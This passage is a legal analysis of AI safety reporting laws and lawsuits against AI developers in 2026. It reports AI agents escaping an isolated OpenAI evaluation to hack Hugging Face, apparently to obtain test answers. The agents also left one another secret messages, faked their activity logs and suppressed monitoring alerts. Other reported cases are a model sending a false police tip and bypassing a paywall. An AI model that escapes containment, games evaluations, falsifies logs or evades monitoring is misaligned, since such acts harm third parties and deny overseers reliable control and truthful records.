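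Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed this protection. An engineer who discovers a danger but has no safety responsibilities is not a "covered employee". California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting suspected violations of law, but protection is less certain when the danger breaks no law.

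The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that fine. An injured person cannot sue under the transparency provisions, though an employee can sue over retaliation.

### SB 53 in practice

The first public accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety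 law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company said it needed those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which its tests had not shown. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

SB 53's good-faith exception protects some statements, but it does not cover a failure to follow a framework. If the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework is correct, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading would not necessarily be a defense. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and ambiguous wording would make a violation harder to prove. A developer can reduce its exposure under such a law by promising less. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

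A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident.

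Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require types of harm that had not occurred, which left only the fourth to consider. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but public information did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Although the breakout happened during an evaluation, OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because nobody had been physically injured and the financial damage was limited.

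On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, independent investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings are much better evidence of deception than was available in July, but they do not show whether the risk of a catastrophe had increased. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

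The older product and chemical laws would have handled a comparable discovery differently, because they require companies to report evidence of danger. SB 53 mostly requires incident reports after people have been hurt, when the government would probably have heard about the event anyway. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers also report thefts of model weights, losses of control and unexpected dangerous abilities, even if nobody has been harmed. They accept that this would mean more reports, and suggest keeping most of them short and allowing more time when no urgent response is needed.

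In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules, some of which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, are not law. They include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

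No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. Both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

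The main difference is the deadline. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also write rules, which could clarify what developers must report without new legislation. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, their owners. They must also help pay for the office (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

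Penalties under New York's RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act has no whistleblower protections or audit requirement. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so if the Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition, New York's shorter deadline would not have applied to it.

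### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models available in Europe, wherever their developers are based. It imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

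The developer then has to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, which is close to a duty to warn deployers. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights.

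The act does not define "undue delay" for these models, but a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death; and
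- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers that sign the code also agree to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks before releasing it in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

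One suicide to which a chatbot contributed could therefore be reportable in Europe, whereas California's law requires a report only for a far larger catastrophe. It may still be hard to decide whether the chatbot contributed. The European act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption could apply to an accident involving an unreleased model, but it may not if a released model was also involved.

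The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

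### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Europeans injured by AI will rely partly on a new Product Liability Directive for compensation, because the AI Act provides none. EU countries must write the Directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

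Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so a child who develops a diagnosed disorder because of a chatbot could have a claim that American negligence law might reject. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that arise after release, including those caused by missing safety updates. But the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A developer may therefore argue that a chatbot's advice is information, much as American publishers have argued about books.

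The directive also makes it easier for injured people to obtain a company's safety tests. If they present enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad discovery, but many European countries have had nothing comparable.

If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A further rule, which suits AI particularly well, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

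Suppose a family shows that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself after a very long conversation, but the family's experts cannot explain why the model did so. The court could presume a defect, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption with its own test results. If it had never tested long conversations, it would have little evidence to present. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. EU countries can restrict this defense.

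### The laws compared

The Product Liability Directive creates a duty to an injured claimant rather than to a regulator, but it can lead to the disclosure of the same test results.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Recipient | Deadline | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act § 15(b) | Information suggesting a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | Up to $17.15 million for a related series; prison for deliberate violations |
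| Toxic Substances Control Act § 8(e) | Information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk | EPA | 30 days; 24 hours in an emergency | Daily fines; criminal penalties for deliberate violations |
| California Penal Code § 387 | Actual knowledge of a serious concealed danger | Cal/OSHA and affected employees | 15 days; immediately if the danger is imminent | Up to three years in prison for managers; up to $1 million for corporations |
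| SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million per violation |
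| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A court order after a plausible claim of injury | The claimant | Set by the court | Presumption that the product was defective |

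Hardly any of these reports go to the people at risk. Regulators may pass a warning on, but under SB 53 the Office of Emergency Services must protect trade secrets and does not have to alert users. A developer that has reported a danger to a regulator may still owe its users a warning under tort law.

### How breaking a statute helps to prove negligence

A family that cannot sue under SB 53 may still be able to use a violation in a negligence case. If a defendant broke a statute designed to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat this as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

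1. The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of a kind that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was designed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test dangerous models only on computers with no internet connection, but runs one on a connected machine to save time. The model attacks a hospital network, and a patient dies. The patient's family has a strong argument that the developer broke its framework, that the breach caused the death, and that SB 53 exists to prevent AI cyberattacks. The developer could reply that the law concerns only catastrophes and that one death falls far short of the threshold. Even if a judge agreed and refused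 to apply the presumption, the jury could still treat the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

A late incident report would be less useful because the family would have to prove that a prompt report would have prevented the death, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to make a developer stop. The presumption also would not help the family of a suicidal user, since the legislature did not design SB 53 to prevent suicides.

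Courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. SB 53 expressly leaves other duties and remedies in place. A developer that has published its framework and met every deadline can therefore still lose a failure-to-warn suit.

### Proposed liability laws

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle some of the questions in current chatbot lawsuits. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk that it knew or should have known about. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Congress has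 not passed it.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It too would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its failure-to-warn rule keeps the "knew or should have known" test but specifies that distributors, deployers and end users must be warned. A warning would have to be good enough to help them avoid the harm. Judges would also have to consider how independent and thorough a developer's safety tests were.

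The model bill's most unusual provision would require developers to keep their evaluation results, red-teaming reports, incident reports and logs of model behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could infer that those records would have hurt the developer's case. This would help a plaintiff whose lawyers had to reconstruct a test on a model that no longer exists. The provision could also require companies to store much sensitive information, and the bill does not explain how to reconcile keeping the logs with protecting users' privacy.

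The model bill would also void contracts that make a deployer cover a developer's liability. That would protect a small business that had no way to test the model it bought. But it would stop large companies from negotiating such terms where they are sensible, for instance when the deployer wants to remove a safeguard.

### Federal preemption

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law or a general ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also requested a proposal for federal legislation to replace many of those laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law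 Review.

A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

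Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule, because a developer releases the same model in every state and may soon have to meet several deadlines for reporting the same event. But the current laws are similar, and a company could satisfy most of them by preparing one report for the earliest deadline. Federal preemption without a replacement would remove the duty to report.

The effect of a federal law on injured people would depend on its wording. If it displaced only state reporting rules, it would not affect failure-to-warn suits. If it barred any state "requirement" concerning AI safety, developers would argue that the word covered jury verdicts too, as cigarette companies did with some success. Congress could avoid that dispute by expressly preserving injury and fraud claims. The AI LEAD Act would go further, displacing only state laws that conflict with it and allowing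 states to give people stronger protection.

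## Claims that AI companies concealed risks from the public and investors, 2026

By early December 2026, before Congress had settled what AI developers must disclose, attorneys general in at least 11 states had sued OpenAI, largely under consumer protection statutes that predate chatbots by decades. Every state has such a statute, and many follow the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

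An attorney general who sues under one of these statutes represents the public rather than a particular victim, and usually asks for penalties and a court order. In Florida, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to find anyone the statement injured. If the chatbot company published its misleading 99 percent figure for safe answers, an attorney general could sue that day, before any family had an injury to sue over.

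The state must identify a misleading message on a subject that matters to consumers. Courts generally disregard puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to take as a factual claim. A court would probably treat "Safety is core to our mission" as puffery, but it could check a claim such as "we test every model for three months."

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one over the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

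Florida claims that the missing warnings were both a consumer protection violation and a tort. For the tort claims, it must prove that better warnings would have prevented actual damage. For the consumer claims, it can ask for up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful under the statute if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Common-law fraud ordinarily requires more than that, so Florida's allegation that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers may be too weak for the fraud count.

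Among other statements, Florida challenges an OpenAI social media post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state alleges that the free version does not verify users' ages, and that parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI could reply that "helps" is a weak promise and that some protections apply automatically. But the post makes a claim about how the product treats a particular group of users, so a judge is less likely to dismiss it as puffery.

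The state also cites a series of internal warnings and disputes:

- In December 2022 Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved.
- In 2023 Altman allegedly said that, on legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
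- OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI, but allegedly gave it 1 or 2 percent.
- In 2024 OpenAI allegedly cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google model. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time.

Florida took most of this from press reports and from testimony in other lawsuits, so the state will need witnesses or documents to prove it. The warnings also only partly match the alleged injuries. The team that did not get its computing power was worried about AI escaping human control, not about teenagers becoming dependent on a chatbot. The shortened GPT-4o tests are more useful because several of the people whose deaths or delusions Florida describes had used that model. But they are better evidence of carelessness than of concealment, since a company that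 skips a test may not learn what the test would have found.

Some of Florida's most direct evidence that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the risks was already public. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes".

### The other states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints had long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems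 that carry out tasks with little human direction.

The states treat OpenAI's unfulfilled computing pledge as part of a façade of safety. The pledge was specific, but breaking a promise is not necessarily deceptive. The states would have a better claim if they could prove OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or kept citing it after abandoning it. They also challenge the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. A parent choosing apps for a child is much more likely to rely on an age rating than on a pledge about computing power.

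Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. In response to the eight October suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. None of these courts has to follow the others, so courts in Idaho and Kansas could rule differently on the same advertisement.

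### California v. OpenAI

California's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models, not what ChatGPT tells users. It centers on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

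California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its experimental models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it broke its own internal policies and removed safeguards from models during experiments.

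A company can have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards for a test. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But without the safeguards, it matters much more that the test environment is isolated and that the company describes that isolation accurately.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI would have had actual knowledge of the danger if it ignored the signs, but might only have been careless if it missed them. The state may not have to prove which happened, because a business practice can be "fraudulent" under California's Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The law also prohibits unlawful and unfair practices.

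OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. California says the undisclosed incidents may be worse than the public realizes and accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details. The state alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

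The gap of more than 50 incidents does not prove deception. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow group of incidents, and to a state office rather than the public. The gap matters most if OpenAI implied that the 27 were all it knew of, which would be a half-truth. The state would have a weaker claim if OpenAI presented them as examples or as the cases it had finished investigating.

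OpenAI could argue that its posts about safety testing were part of a public debate, not advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated them as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. California would still have to show that OpenAI's statements mattered to customers. A business that lets OpenAI's agents into its own network probably cares how the company isolates its test computers, though a student using ChatGPT for homework may not.

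The state's other claim is public nuisance. OpenAI controlled the tests as they ran, so it cannot use the pigment makers' argument that they no longer controlled the hazard. The harm also reached outsiders who had never used ChatGPT. That makes the claim more like a traditional nuisance case, such as one against a company that stored explosives beside a road, than a case about a product in private homes. OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one company, even together with several similar break-ins, does not interfere with a right of the whole public.

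**The remedies.** California wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 53 undisclosed incidents, the two defendants would owe:

53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000

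If it instead counted every Californian who read a misleading statement, and one million people had done so (an invented figure), they could owe:

1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

A judge can set a lower amount for each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for pelvic mesh marketing that left out or played down known risks. The courts counted individual brochures and other communications as violations. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the penalties.

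OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

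If every lab has the same problem, that is some evidence that it is hard to solve, which could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable. This does little to answer the deception claim, because other companies' difficulties do not make OpenAI's statements about its own tests true. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI did not try to hide the July attack after learning of it, but they came too late to correct anything it had told the public before July.

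Bonta also cites OpenAI's later publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research published a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These are evidence of what OpenAI knew by the autumn, which would matter if it kept giving the same assurances afterward, but they do not prove what it knew when it set up the July tests.

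### The advocacy groups' suit and the FTC

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no company had filed a response.

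The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings and accepts them as accurate, rather than mainly accusing the companies of hiding the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiff groups argue that companies that believe such things, and have no reliable way to control their models, are breaking the law by continuing.

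A warning could not resolve this complaint, because someone who learns that an AI system might cause a pandemic cannot avoid the risk by declining to use the system. Similarly, a child beside a busy road in 1925 could not avoid leaded exhaust.

The groups face difficulties that Bonta does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter a threat to its existing mission, but not by spending money on the lawsuit itself. The groups must also persuade a judge that developing advanced AI is itself unlawful or unfair, though no legislature has banned it. An executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is an opinion about the future, and is weaker evidence of present danger than a test result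 or an incident. Even a sympathetic judge might prefer to let Congress decide whether to halt an entire industry's research.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas, which are requests for evidence and not accusations, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

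The FTC's test for deception is close to Florida's, but the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. It can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order.

### When companies must tell investors

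Investors have different rights from consumers. Under *Macquarie*, a case about fuel storage, investors who sue under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that was misleading because of what the company left out. That statement can be in the company's own list of risks.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably bring immediate attention from regulators, and the company kept quiet. Its parent, Alphabet, had already told investors that privacy problems could damage its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risks had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over those reports. The court reasoned that a company may mislead investors if it warns that something could happen when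 it knows that it already has. The ruling came before trial, so the court assumed that the investors' allegations were true. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

Suppose the company with the faulty chatbot is publicly traded and warns investors that its models "could" produce harmful replies, although testers have already seen the chatbot encourage self-harm. Under *Alphabet*, an investor could argue that the company concealed a known problem by saying "could." The company would respond that investors knew every chatbot sometimes produces bad replies. The outcome would depend on whether the problem was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its likely effect on the company. This is close to the P ×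 L in the negligence formula, except that the loss is to the company's value. A fault that rarely hurts anyone could still be material if one death might bring lawsuits and a ban.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It covers the registration statement, which includes the prospectus given to buyers. Investors can sue if the document contained a material false statement, omitted something needed to prevent it from misleading, or left out a material fact that the rules required. Those rules require a discussion of the main factors that make the investment risky, so omitting one can be enough even if it doesn't make any other statement misleading. Investors don't have to prove intent or, in most cases, that they read the document. The company is liable even if it was careful, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. Buyers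 must trace their shares to that registration statement, and the company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the loss.

Anthropic's 2026 registration statement shows how these rules might apply to an AI developer. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, the company warned in a November 10 amendment, shortly before its shares began trading, that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. This warning looks much safer under *Alphabet* than Google's did, because the catastrophe it describes has not happened. It is also unusually blunt, so an investor who lost money after such an event could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

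Claims based on smaller incidents would require a more careful comparison of what a company disclosed with what it knew. The advocacy groups cite October news reports that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. If any company's prospectus described unauthorized actions by its models only as a future possibility, an investor could cite incidents like these to argue that it was misleading. The company might answer that it had described the incidents elsewhere in the document, that the market already knew about them from the news, or that they were too minor to affect the share price. None of this suggests that Anthropic's prospectus was misleading. Showing that would require comparing the whole document with what Anthropic knew at the time.

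A prospectus is written for investors, so it does little to warn users, but it can still be evidence against the company in other cases. The advocacy groups quoted Anthropic's insurance warning in their complaint two days after the company filed the prospectus.

### The comparison with tobacco

In the racketeering case, Judge Kessler found after a long trial that the cigarette companies had committed fraud. The claims against OpenAI are still allegations, and the other AI developers have published different things, which limits how far the two records can be compared.

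| | Cigarette companies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knew | Its scientists accepted that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive | It had documented self-harm failures and the risk of emotional reliance; California alleges that it also knew its test models were dangerous |
| What it said publicly | It denied or disputed the main risks for decades | It warned of serious risks from AI but also advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and described its testing as secure |
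| What it published voluntarily | Reassuring advertisements and selected research | System cards, accounts of its own failures and a report on the July attack |
| What it withheld | Research and internal documents that contradicted its denials | Details of more than 50 loss-of-control incidents, according to California |

The largest difference between the cigarette and AI companies is what they published voluntarily. The cigarette companies' most damaging documents became public through a leak and years of litigation, whereas much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own website, including its account of the sycophantic update and its admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, while Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

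The developers' best answer to a claim of concealment is that they disclosed the risks themselves. It is difficult to argue that a company intended to hide a danger it had described in a public report, and a consumer protection suit is weaker if the allegedly missing facts were easy to find. Developers can add that they published most of this material voluntarily, and that outside researchers used it to identify the problems the states now cite.

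Public warnings are a better defense against claims of concealment for some risks than for others. A parent who hears that AI might destroy humanity does not learn that ChatGPT may become less safe after several hundred messages. Even a specific disclosure, such as the 2024 system card's passage on emotional reliance, would probably not reach a parent who saw the advertisement about teenagers' safety. Exxon has a similar problem when it cites its scientists' journal articles as public disclosure.

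## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

Several of the lawsuits against OpenAI quote its own publications. A lawyer at a rival company could conclude that these cases would be weaker if OpenAI had published less, written less down or never run the tests. If knowing about a danger creates liability, a company may decide that it is safer not to look for dangers. Courts have the most trouble detecting a decision not to test, because there are no results for a plaintiff to demand.

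### The argument from toxic chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) likewise found that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. Wagner partly blamed injury law. A person who gets cancer decades after exposure needs scientific evidence that the chemical can cause such an illness. If the manufacturer never studied the chemical, probably nobody else did, so the suit fails. A manufacturer that runs tests may produce the evidence that defeats it in court. Some states excuse a company whose research was state of the art, but plaintiffs can often choose a state that doesn't, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short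 of that standard.

Some of this ignorance is unavoidable. A laboratory would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. But basic screening is affordable, and Wagner wanted courts to stop holding its absence against victims. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, a court would presume that its chemical had caused a plausibly related illness in someone exposed to it. A manufacturer whose comprehensive tests had found a low risk would be immune from suit, even if later research proved the chemical harmful.

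Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, went further that year in *Eliminating General Causation*. She proposed that victims should no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their kind of illness, and that companies should be liable for failing to develop and share information about its risks. Courts did not adopt her proposal. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, which defends the traditional rule, describes a broad consensus among courts that plaintiffs must show that the substance can cause their kind of injury.

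The argument fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner conceded that it may not apply when an injury appears immediately after exposure, because the cause is then easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a suicide hours before it happens, the transcript is evidence of the cause, and the family may find it on the victim's phone. Like a slow-developing cancer, dependence that builds up over a year has many possible causes, and the data needed to separate them are mostly in the developer's logs.

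### Why a disclosure law can reduce testing

A law that makes companies publish their results can have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled a company that can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. Customers cannot observe the harm themselves or tell whether the company has tested. If disclosure is mandatory and the company is not liable for injuries, the test is worth this much to the company:

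value of testing = E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here h is the expected harm, π is the company's profit when customers believe the harm is at a given level, and E means an average. The first term is the company's average profit if it learns and publishes the truth. The second is its profit if it doesn't test and customers assume an average risk.

Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $10 million if customers know it is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous and $5 million if they assume an average risk. Under mandatory disclosure, testing raises the expected profit from $5 million to $6 million, so the company won't test if a test costs $2 million.

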